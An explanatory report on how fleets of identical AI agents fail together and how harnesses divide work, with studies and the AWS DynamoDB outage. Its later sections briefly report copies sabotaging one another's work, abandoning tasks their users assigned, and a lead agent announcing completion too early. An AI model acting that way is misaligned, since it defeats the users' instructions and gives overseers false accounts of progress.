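# Emergent failures in fleets of identical AI agents

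## What copies of one agent share, and four ways they fail together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, with software tools or in the physical world, rather than only answering questions. Warehouse robots, driverless cars, and coding assistants that edit files and run tests are all agents. Because an agent is largely software, its operator can run many instances of it. A copy is one running instance, with the same model and usually the same instructions as the others. A fleet is many copies running at the same time in a shared environment. The harness is the ordinary software that starts the copies, gives them tasks and tools, and collects their work.

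A fleet can fail even when every copy works and none intends harm. The copies may wait for one another forever, use up a shared resource, all pick the same option, or all make the same mistake. Computer scientists have studied parts of this problem since the 1960s, in programs that compete for memory or files. Language models add a complication because each copy reasons its way to an action, and identical copies tend to reach the same one.

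Fleets are already large. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports a January interview with an engineer at Cursor, an AI coding tools company whose agents wrote a web browser from scratch. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 per machine. The harness divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents" settled a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents needed about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also gives the number of agents as 10,000.

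### What the copies have in common

Copies of one agent run on the same model, so they have the same weights (the numbers set by training), the same knowledge and the same blind spots. They usually have the same instructions and tools as well. They also share their surroundings, which is easier to overlook. They read the same documents and search results, call the same outside services, and turn to the same few people when they get stuck. They often act at the same moment, because one schedule or outside event triggers them all. For example, if a thousand copies all need a human decision at nine in the morning, there may be only three people to ask.

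Fewer things can differ between copies. One is the outcome of random sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and the software draws from them, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different text. Copies can also differ in context (what each has read and done so far), identity (a number or a name), and position (such as a place on the road or a folder in a codebase).

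An identifier in the prompt may not make copies of an agent behave differently. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents, which could not communicate, to join an activity or stay out. The best result came when about a third joined. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and joined if it fell in the lowest third of its possible range. This worked well when each agent had a private random identifier. When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices.

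The researchers then gave each agent its own identifier again, but used a common format that begins with the time of creation, and created all four in the same millisecond. The leading digits were identical and low, and between 93% and 95% of the agents joined. Although their full identifiers differed, the agents made this decision much as if they shared one.

### Why identical copies collide

Results like these follow from a symmetry principle: identical deterministic agents that see the same thing do the same thing. (A deterministic agent has no randomness, so the same input always gives the same output.) In symbols, if agents *i* and *j* follow the same policy π, and their observations *o* are equal, then π(*oᵢ*) = π(*oⱼ*). This is close to a tautology, but it matters because the symmetry tends to persist. Two copies that start alike and act alike will usually see the same thing in the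 next round, so they act alike again. A cleverer policy doesn't break the symmetry, since both copies have it. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace the formal result to Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that identical processors without names cannot break their symmetry deterministically. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which agents around a ring try to take a different colour from their neighbours, excludes deterministic greedy rules because they provably fail there.

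Two copies of an agent meet head-on in a corridor with a window side and a wall side. Each sees another agent ahead and both sides free. They can pass only if they choose different sides. If their policy is "take the window side", both take it and block each other. If the policy adds "when blocked, switch", both switch and block each other again. They can repeat this indefinitely. This is called livelock, in which agents keep acting but their actions cancel out.

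If each copy now tosses a fair coin every round, two of the four equally likely outcomes let them pass, so the chance of passing is 1/2 per round. The average wait is 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2 rounds, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten is 1 in 1,024. The coin toss is an example of symmetry breaking, meaning anything that makes identical agents act differently, including an identity number or a fixed order of turns.

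Language models sample randomly, which can help two copies get past each other, but it helps less the more strongly both favor the same side. If each copy picks the window side with probability *p*, the two pass with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) per round. At *p* = 0.95, that is under 10%, so passing takes ten to eleven rounds on average. At *p* = 0.99, it takes about fifty.

Current models differ widely in this respect. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, put twelve copies on a three-lane circular track, six going each way, with no memory and a view of two cells ahead and behind. When a copy was blocked and nothing around it had changed, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a different answer about half the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. In the two-sided corridor, where exactly one of the blocked pair has to change its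 mind, those rates would mean about two rounds for Opus and ten for Astra. These estimates are rough because the real track had more moves and other traffic. The traffic helped, because in most meetings one copy could see a third agent that the other could not, and this difference in position was sometimes enough to separate them. Even so, Astra got past within the round only about a fifth of the time. This rose to about half when Wang offered it a "die", a tool that draws a move at random with weights the model sets. Each condition was a single run of 100 rounds, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the gap between the models.

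The same imbalance appears in tasks that don't involve corridors. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Two copies of one model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When they were rewarded for differing from their partner, agreement fell to 27% for the copies and 4% for the people. Raising the sampling temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered agreement, but never to the level of the people. Models that reason at length before answering were better at differing, and agreement fell to 11% or 12% for four of the 16 models. The answers date from November 2025, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

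Giving copies different role names is also a weaker remedy than it seems. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies had to collect balls from a table, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for it. With sampling randomness turned off, the pairs did not complete a single episode, whether or not one copy was named Leader and the other Follower. The copies collided, corrected in the same way and collided again, because the names did not settle which balls each copy should take. Roles began to help once the copies considered them together with the scene and used both to divide the balls.

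Copies can still fail to coordinate when they are told that they are playing with copies of themselves. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told thirteen models this before one-round games without communication. Identical reasoning helped when the players gained by matching, but when they gained by differing, several of the smaller open models came close to the worst possible joint result. The two stronger commercial models mostly avoided this. Scores dropped in team games with four to six copies, which only the smaller models played. Because every copy in the study was given the information, the results cannot show what effect it had. Ballestero and colleagues varied this information and found little effect on average.

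### Deadlock, contention, herding and correlated error

Deadlock occurs when each of several agents waits for something another holds, so that none can proceed. In the textbook example, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, every fork is taken and everyone waits for the right one. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a language model play the philosophers, all acting at once. Deadlock occurred in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three other models in between. A program that chose its moves at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, because its five instances did not all do the same thing. Randomised protocols are a standard remedy for deadlock for the same reason.

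Contention is a loss of speed or service that happens when several agents want the same limited resource at once, as when the hot water in a block of flats runs out at seven in the morning. It eases when demand falls, whereas a deadlock lasts until something breaks it.

Herding means that many agents make the same choice because they reason alike from the same information or follow one another. For example, a navigation app can jam a quiet street by sending every driver down it to avoid a jam elsewhere. Correlated error means that copies are wrong on the same cases more often than independent agents would be. Pupils who all learned from a textbook with a misprint will get the same question wrong, and comparing answers will make them more confident in the wrong answer.

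These four failures arise in two ways. Deadlock and contention come from interaction, because the copies get in each other's way, and neither would happen if each copy ran alone. Correlated error comes from a common cause, a single fault or event that affects every copy, and would happen even if the copies never interacted. Herding can arise either way. A common shock (one outside event that changes every copy's situation at the same moment) can also lead to contention by sending the whole fleet to the same resource. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, listing "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models break on the same inputs, separately from errors that spread from agent to agent.

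The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Turn-taking, locks and assigned tasks address interaction problems but not a shared blind spot. Adding a different model may catch the blind spot, but two different robots can block an aisle just as identical ones can. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, the agents exchanged no messages, so there was no communication for better rules to improve.

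A failure is emergent if it belongs to the fleet and not to the agent. A simple test is to give one copy the task alone, with the same tools and instructions. The failure is emergent if that copy succeeds alone but fails among many; if it also fails alone, the fleet has an ordinary bug repeated in many places. For example, guessing a hidden number by halving the range works for a single guesser. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents guessed and received feedback on the joint result, and the method broke down because the feedback also reflected everyone else's changes. Copies of one model, Qwen3, often correctly noted in their written reasoning that the group was oscillating, but they still could not settle.

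Correlated error fits the test less neatly, because a copy that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout also misreads it when working alone. If that copy is one of many different clerks, the error does little damage and a colleague will probably catch it. With a thousand copies and no other clerks, every invoice from that supplier is processed wrongly on the same day, and a copy assigned to check the work makes the same mistake. Correlated error therefore meets the test only if "succeeds" means that the business around the agent can absorb its errors. By that definition, a single copy may succeed where the fleet fails. Reid and colleagues make the general point that individually safe agents are not guaranteed to be safe together.

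### What sameness is good for

One good reason to run identical copies anyway is that a fleet of them is easier to predict. Wang measured how single copies of four models responded when blocked from any improvement, then ran a puzzle in which each of 81 copies had to take a different role from its neighbours. Based on the single-copy measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 had a 94% chance of solving the puzzle within 40 rounds, and the other three models had at most an 8% chance. Claude Opus 5.5 solved it from both starting positions, while the others were still in conflict at round 40. Ezaki and colleagues also predicted group results from tests on single agents, but 21 of their 89 advance predictions failed. An emergent failure can therefore be foreseeable from one copy, provided someone measures the relevant behaviour.

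Copies are also simpler to maintain. Partway through the mathematics run, OpenAI used a single upgrade to move all its agents to a further-trained version of the model. A faulty upgrade would have reached them all just as easily. Copies are easy to replace, too. Wang points out that agents with no memory or identifiers can be added or removed without synchronising any state, although a copy halfway through a long task is no longer interchangeable with a fresh one.

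Identical copies are also very good at agreeing without talking. When rewarded for matching their partner, copies in the study by Ballestero and colleagues gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Some of this ability carries over between different models. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small experiment with models from five companies, all five answered "7" when asked to match one another on a number between 1 and 10, though they agreed much less on open-ended prompts. Agreeing on a convention can solve the corridor problem if the convention sends the copies to opposite sides. Two copies that both follow "keep to your own right" pass every time without flipping a coin, because they face opposite ways, whereas "take the window side" makes them collide every time.

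## Dividing the work so that copies do not repeat or undo it

A convention such as "keep right" settles a meeting between two copies, but it doesn't tell a fleet which of a hundred open jobs each copy should start on. If the harness leaves that choice to the copies, some will start the same job. The expected waste is easy to work out. Suppose each copy picks task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the others. The chance that all *N* copies pass it over is (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ, so the expected number of different tasks with at least one copy on them is

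Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ]

If 16 copies choose independently among 100 equally attractive tasks, they cover about 14.9 distinct tasks on average, so duplication wastes roughly one copy's work. If each copy instead has a 50% chance of choosing the most obvious task, with the rest split evenly among the other 99, average coverage drops to about 8.7 tasks, and nearly half the copies repeat what another is doing. Doubling that fleet to 32 copies raises coverage only to about 15.8 tasks, barely more than 16 copies with even preferences cover.

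Copies of one model tend to favour the same options, so the lopsided case is more realistic. In an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, 18 of 30 copies that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name. Overlap is also common in ordinary software work. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) by coding agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. When the researchers replayed pairs of requests from the same agent product, 19.8% of the pairs conflicted in the text of the code. They did not draw that sample to represent all pull requests, so the figure is only a rough guide.

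### Claim files in a compiler project

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a fleet that divided its work with text files. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel.

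The copies had no planner and no way to message each other. Before starting a task, a copy claimed it by writing a file named after the task into a shared folder managed by Git, a version-control program. Git rejects an upload that does not build on the latest shared version, so when two copies claimed the same task, the slower one's upload failed and it had to choose another. A copy that finished its task merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Carlini noticed that the copies usually went for the "next most obvious" problem, which is the lopsided case in the formula, but the claim files made the second copy to choose that problem move on to another.

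This worked as long as there were many separate failing tests, and later when each copy took a different open-source program to compile. It failed with the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task, so the copies had no separate tasks to claim. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies achieved no more than one. In the formula, one task had probability 1, so coverage was 1 for any number of copies.

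Carlini fixed this by splitting the one task into many. GCC, a long-established compiler, already compiled the kernel correctly, so a new harness used it for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the harness could move some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down which ones caused the failure. The copies found different bugs because they worked with different random subsets. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

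Carlini used the same method in the tests. A quick option ran a random 1% or 10% of them, with a sample that stayed fixed for each copy but differed between copies. Each copy could therefore tell exactly when it had broken something, and the fleet still covered all the tests. Task claims did not stop copies from writing functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, so Carlini assigned one copy to find and merge duplicates.

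A claim that disappears on completion also leaves a gap, because it keeps two copies from doing a task at the same time but doesn't stop a third from starting it again the next day. Preventing that requires a record that the work is done. In the compiler project, a passing test served as that record. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) measured repeated work among 32 simple simulated agents, not language models, that drew on an overlapping pool of tasks. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated a finished task. Locks alone reduced this only to 64%. With locks and a shared list of finished tasks, it fell to zero, and the number of distinct tasks finished per round rose from 2.3 to 8. The zero was nearly guaranteed, since the simulated agents always obeyed the list. The 64% figure is more useful because many harnesses use only locks.

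### From one shared lock to planners at Cursor

Cursor's browser project started from a similar idea with far more agents and got a worse result. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and, at greater length, *Towards self-driving codebases* describe how the harness changed. At first, agents of equal rank read one shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task in it and updated their status. To prevent simultaneous claims, an agent had to lock the file before changing it.

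Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some edited the file without a lock. More prompting did not help. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three in the earlier account, and of one to three in the later one. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so if each agent needs it for a share *s* of its working cycle, a fleet of any size can do the work of at most 1/*s* agents. An output of two or three agents corresponds to a share between a third and a half.

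The difference from the compiler project is probably due in part to what the agents had to lock. Each of Carlini's copies created its own small file, and Git resolved any conflicts. Cursor's agents all had to lock the same file, and each had to remember to release it.

Lin then tried optimistic concurrency, in which any agent could read freely but a write failed if the state had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents became risk-averse. They made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, so work continued for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the difficult parts.

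So the next designs gave agents different roles. One design could move only as fast as its slowest worker. In another, a single lead agent had so many duties that it paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and announced completion too early. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It issues specific tasks, and when part of the goal is large enough, it creates a subplanner that takes over that part and can subdivide it again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the codebase without communicating with other workers, and sends the planner a note with its results and any concerns. Workers no longer have to negotiate over tasks, though two planners can still issue overlapping ones.

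Two of Cursor's safeguards did harm. The first was an integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged everyone's changes, which left hundreds of workers waiting on a single agent. Lin removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. The second was a requirement that the code be entirely correct before every commit (a saved set of changes). A single typo could then halt the whole system, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another's repairs. As in the kernel stall, agents converged on a single obvious task, but here the rule created that task. Lin instead tolerated a small, steady error rate and had an agent clean up a separate branch before release.

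The final system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. By then the main limits were the disk, which hundreds of agents saturated by compiling at once, and the shared locks in tools such as Git and Cargo (Rust's build tool). These locks hardly matter to one programmer but hold up hundreds of agents. In a later run, agents split the codebase into many self-contained packages, which reduced the waiting and increased throughput several-fold.

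Both accounts come from the company that built the system, and Lin changed models and prompts along the way. They are good evidence of how each design failed, but weaker evidence of how much of the final throughput came from the planners.

### Five ways to claim a task

The simplest way for a copy to claim a task is to lock it. The copy asks a lock service for the task, and the service records it as the holder if the task is free. Other copies wait or look for other work until the holder finishes and releases the lock. Most such locks are advisory. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, explains that a lock in Google's Chubby conflicts only with other attempts to take the same lock. It does not stop a program from changing the file it protects, which is how Cursor's agents could edit the shared file without holding the lock. The argument for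 locking is that a copy claims a task before working on it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking where wasting a model call is worse than losing the collaboration the lock prevents.

An ordinary lock stays locked if the copy holding it crashes. A lease expires unless its holder keeps renewing it, so another copy can take over if the renewals stop. In the Chubby lock service, the default extension is 12 seconds. For language-model agents, the harness should do the renewing, because a copy can't renew a lease in the middle of a long piece of reasoning, and a short lease would run out while the copy was still working.

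When leases expire, one client can overwrite another's work, as Kleppmann (2016) shows in *How to do distributed locking*. In his example, client 1 takes a lease and then freezes. The lease expires, and client 2 takes it over and writes to the file. Client 1 then resumes without detecting that its lease has expired, and overwrites client 2's work. Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because the client can freeze between the check and the write.

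The solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the service grants the lock. Client 1 gets 33 and client 2 gets 34, and each sends its number with its write. The storage system has already accepted a write marked 34, so it rejects the late one marked 33. Chubby has the same mechanism. This works only if the storage system checks the numbers. For systems that can't, Chubby can stop other clients from taking a failed holder's lock for up to a minute, which Burrows calls imperfect.

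How much protection a lock needs depends on what happens if it fails. Kleppmann separates locks for efficiency, where a failure means doing the same work twice, from locks for correctness, where it means corrupted data or worse. A plain lock is good enough to keep two copies from researching the same question, since a failure wastes only some money. If two copies might both update a patient's prescription, they need a fencing token or an equivalent check.

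With optimistic concurrency, copies don't wait for one another. A copy reads version 7 of a record, does its work, and submits the change on condition that the record is still at version 7. If another copy has changed it in the meantime, the write fails, and the copy reads the new version and tries again. This wastes little work when clashes are rare. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that choosing the condition is difficult. The system could require that nothing has changed, that nothing the agent read has changed, or only that the fact behind the action still holds. For example, an agent booking a seat needs the seat to still be free, even if the rest of the page has changed.

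That choice matters because language-model agents read so much. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on ten combinations of office and server-management tasks chosen because they clash. Without coordination, the final result was right in 13% of trials. Locks held until the end of the task made most results correct, but the pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other, partly because the two agents were often waiting for each other. Optimistic concurrency ran at 0.93 times the speed of working in sequence and used 83% more tokens, because each failed check discarded a whole run of reasoning. The paper's own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent then repairs only the affected part of its plan, if any. This was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence, with correctness about 5% lower. Because the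 tasks were chosen to clash, these figures are close to the worst case for the older methods.

Under central assignment, copies do not claim tasks, because a planner or the harness assigns each task to one copy. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares this with warning agents about clashes as they occur. When *n* agents rewrote one file at the same time, *n* − 1 conflicts occurred both without coordination and with warnings, which always came too late. When a planner scheduled the edits, no conflicts occurred at any size tested, up to 32 agents. The scenarios were scripted, so this result confirms that the scheduling logic works but is little evidence of how well a real planner would foresee clashes. A planner also has to know enough about the tasks to separate them, and it can become a bottleneck.

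| Way to claim | Suits | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Work that is expensive to redo | Copies mostly wait; locks outlive their holders |
| Lease | Copies that may crash or hang | Two copies report finishing the same task |
| Lease with fencing token | Writes where a late one would do damage | Many rejected writes, which suggests leases are too short |
| Optimistic concurrency | Short edits that seldom overlap | Repeated retries; ever smaller changes |
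| Central assignment | Work that a planner can separate in advance | Idle copies while tasks queue at the planner |

### How a stale check emptied an address book

An outage in October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how a stale claim can cause a failure in ordinary automation, without any language model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race between copies of one program, the DNS Enactor. This program maintained the entries for DynamoDB, AWS's database service, in DNS, the internet's address book. A separate planner kept producing new plans that listed which machines should answer at each address. Three independent copies of the Enactor picked up and applied these plans, so that the service could survive the loss of any one copy.

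Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, unusual delays left one Enactor far behind. Meanwhile the planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting much older plans. At that moment the slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address for the region. Its check was by then out of date, so it did not prevent this. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and this removed every machine address behind the region's main address.

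That left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers restored the DNS entries by 2:25 am, but knock-on failures in other services continued until the afternoon. The copies existed to make the service more reliable. The failure was emergent by the test of running one copy alone, because a single Enactor would have had no other to race against.

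A lock did not prevent this failure. In a talk machine-transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, said that the Enactors used an expiring lock for each address, and that the slow one fell behind because it failed to get the lock several times in a row. When it finally wrote, it properly held a lock it had only just acquired, so a fencing token tied to the lock would have let the write through. The system needed to check the plan's number, not the lock's, in the same operation as the write. An agent makes the same mistake when it checks a ticket at the start of a two-hour task and closes it at the end without checking again.

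### Changes that merge but do not fit together

Claims keep copies off the same item, but two separately claimed items can still clash. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live server cluster. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty software version, while another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the other agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy ended up with the faulty version. The agents never changed the same object, so giving each its own files or services would not have prevented the error.

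Software that merges text automatically can also let two copies take the same task. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote into one document using a data structure that guarantees every participant ends up with the same text, in whatever order edits arrive. To claim a task, a copy wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds, and went ahead if its name was still there. Claiming tasks this way saves work, but updates took 50 milliseconds at the median and 200 at the 95th percentile, so two copies could occasionally both see their own names and start the same task.

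In 600 trials on six small programming tasks, no merge failed, but Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of the results had semantic conflicts, in which the text merges but the code contradicts itself, for example by declaring the same thing twice. The estimate is loose because it rests on manual inspection of 60 runs, and the paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. If those are rates, they don't fit an overall rate of 5–10%. Depending on the task, parallel copies ranged from 21% faster than one agent at a time to 39% slower. When they were slower, they often wrote far more code, so coordination is not the only explanation for the slowdown.

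A larger test separates the effect of dividing work from the difficulty of the work itself. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of requests that two developers might independently make of the same program. Some pairs required conflicting edits to the same code, though a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of these conflicting cases. Two agents working in parallel, each given one request and unaware of the other, did so in 16%. Across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, the average success rate fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two. In 58% of the failures across the parallel set-ups, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two agents' code worked.

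Letting the agents message each other helped little. The best messaging arrangement reached 32% and used more than twice as many tokens as the single agent. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design and still failed, for instance because each left the merging to the other. Letting one agent finish before the other started reached 54%, with about the same number of tokens as the unaware pair. However, the later agent sometimes overwrites the earlier one's work. Showing it the edit history doubled the share of hand-offs in which that happened, from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request.

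Working in sequence is impractical for a hundred agents, but only tasks that touch the same code require it. In another condition, one agent saw both requests and delegated each to a subagent. With Claude Opus 4.8, this reached 58%, close to the single agent's 62%, but the gap was wider for the open-weight models (46% against 60%). The results favour grouping requests that touch the same code under one agent and running the groups in parallel.

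### When more copies are worth having

Some tasks are easier to split than others. Searching for security flaws splits easily because missing one flaw rarely spoils the search for another. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview the same instructions, 15 open-source projects to search and a forum where they could share findings. The copies found 266 flaws. A smaller run of independent copies, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens.

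That overstates the forum's advantage. The independent copies had to search the core code, but about half of the forum's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Anthropic calls the methods complementary because they had only 12 finds in common, but those 12 were more than half of what the independent copies found. The forum did better in this experiment mainly because its copies were free to search where flaws were easy to find. They also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

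Building something together is harder. In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 copies had 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game. As groups grew, a smaller share of their pull requests made it into the game, and the drop was steepest for the older models. Eighty copies of Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each copy kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work. Assigning team roles or naming one copy chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor. Because copies can reach a high merge rate while barely cooperating, a harness should also measure how much they work on one another's files.

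Even when the parts fit together, the gain may be small. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate to parallel subagents, on tasks that involved building whole programs. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. It helped more on hard tasks that involved rebuilding an existing program, which the agent could run for comparison, but some of that apparent benefit came from more checking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent recovered most of the extra gain when the researchers told it to try every command, option and input format of the original program, record the exact outputs, and check each recorded behaviour before finishing. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol checked more without prompting, and the gain from subagents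 shrank.

Dividing the work does not help if the copies' instructions contradict each other. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to move the same program to a different programming language each, without mentioning the other copies. In many runs, the copies mistook each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and sabotaged each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not.

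Even when the copies reach a truce, some users don't get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the job their users had assigned them. Better coordination cannot satisfy three incompatible instructions, so the conflict has to be resolved before the copies start. A harness can keep a list of standing instructions for each shared system and ask a person to decide when a new instruction conflicts with the list.

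## Preventing deadlock when copies need several resources at once

A copy that always releases one lock before asking for another may have to wait, but it can't be part of a deadlock. Deadlock can happen when a job needs two resources at once. Suppose one copy has locked the test database and now needs the staging server, where it can try out new code before release. Another copy has locked the server and now needs the database. Each will keep its lock until it finishes its job, so neither can continue.

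Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, set a version of this problem as an exam question in 1965, with computers competing for tape drives. The dining philosophers problem is the same, but with philosophers at a table competing for forks. In *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, Dijkstra rejects the program in which every philosopher takes the left fork first, because it can deadlock.

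In Dijkstra's repaired program, a hungry philosopher starts eating only when neither neighbour is eating, and one who finishes checks whether either neighbour can now start. In effect, each philosopher takes both forks at once or none. This rules out deadlock but not starvation, in which one member never makes progress while the others do. Two neighbours can alternate so that the philosopher between them never gets to eat. Dijkstra also proposed moving the shared bookkeeping into one extra process, a "secretary" that decides who may proceed. In a fleet of agents, the harness can do that job.

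### Four conditions for deadlock

*System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | How to remove it | Cost in a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one copy can use a resource at a time | Give each copy its own database, or let copies share it for reading | Impossible for things that exist only once, such as a live website |
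| Hold and wait: a copy keeps what it has while waiting for more | Make each copy request everything at once and start only when it has it all | Resources sit idle, and the copy must know its needs in advance |
| No preemption: nothing can take a resource from its holder | Make a copy that meets a refusal release what it holds and request the whole set again | The copy loses work unless it can save its place |
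| Circular wait: each copy in a ring waits for something the next one holds | Number the resources and have every copy take them in ascending order | A copy may have to take something long before it needs it |

In the opening example, each copy could have its own test database, which would take few resources. If the copies have to share one, the harness could give a copy the database only together with the server, or require every copy to take the database before the server.

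Coffman and colleagues described deadlock as exceptional in the systems of their day. It is more likely among language-model agents because they hold resources for so long. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model reasons for seconds or minutes between tool calls that take milliseconds. If it keeps its locks while it reasons, other copies have far more time to take the resources it will need next.

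### Why a fixed order rules out a circle

The proof that ordering works is short. Each resource has a different number, and a copy may request only resources with a higher number than any it already holds. Suppose that *k* copies form a circle. Copy 1 waits for resource *r₁*, which copy 2 holds. Copy 2 waits for *r₂*, which copy 3 holds, and so on, until copy *k* waits for *rₖ*, which copy 1 holds.

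Copy 2 holds *r₁* and has requested *r₂*, so the rule gives *r₁* < *r₂*. The same step applies to each later copy, so

*r₁* < *r₂* < … < *rₖ*

But copy 1 holds *rₖ* and has requested *r₁*, so *rₖ* < *r₁*. The two inequalities can't both be true, so the circle can't exist. Dijkstra makes much the same argument in *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, but calls the trick "ugly" because the numbering is arbitrary.

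Acquiring resources in a fixed order suits identical copies. In the dining philosophers problem, suppose the forks are numbered 1 to 5 around the table. Four of the philosophers have their lower-numbered fork on the left, and the fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1, has it on the right. When all five follow the same instruction to pick up the lower-numbered fork first, four reach left and the fifth reaches right. The numbers on the forks break the symmetry, so the philosophers don't need names or roles.

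The rule prevents deadlock only over resources that have been numbered. Two copies that each wait for the other's review are deadlocked even if neither holds a lock. A copy that holds resource 5 may also discover halfway through a task that it needs resource 2. It then has to release 5, take 2, take 5 again and check whether anything it relied on has changed. This will happen often with language models because, as Lyu and colleagues note, their plans tend to emerge as they work.

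### What identical copies cannot do without chance

Someone has to number the forks, and Lehmann and Rabin (1981) asked in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* what the philosophers could do without that help. They assumed that all philosophers run the same program from the same starting state. They also assumed a fully distributed system with no central process, shared memory or direct messages, where only the two philosophers next to a fork can inspect it. They proved that no deterministic program can guarantee freedom from deadlock under these assumptions.

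In the proof, the philosophers take turns around the table, one small action each. As in the corridor example, philosophers who start a round in the same state also end it in the same state. So if one ever ended a round holding two forks, all of them would, and that would take twice as many forks as there are.

Lehmann and Rabin then gave each philosopher a coin:

1. Toss the coin to choose left or right.
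2. Wait until that fork is free, and take it.
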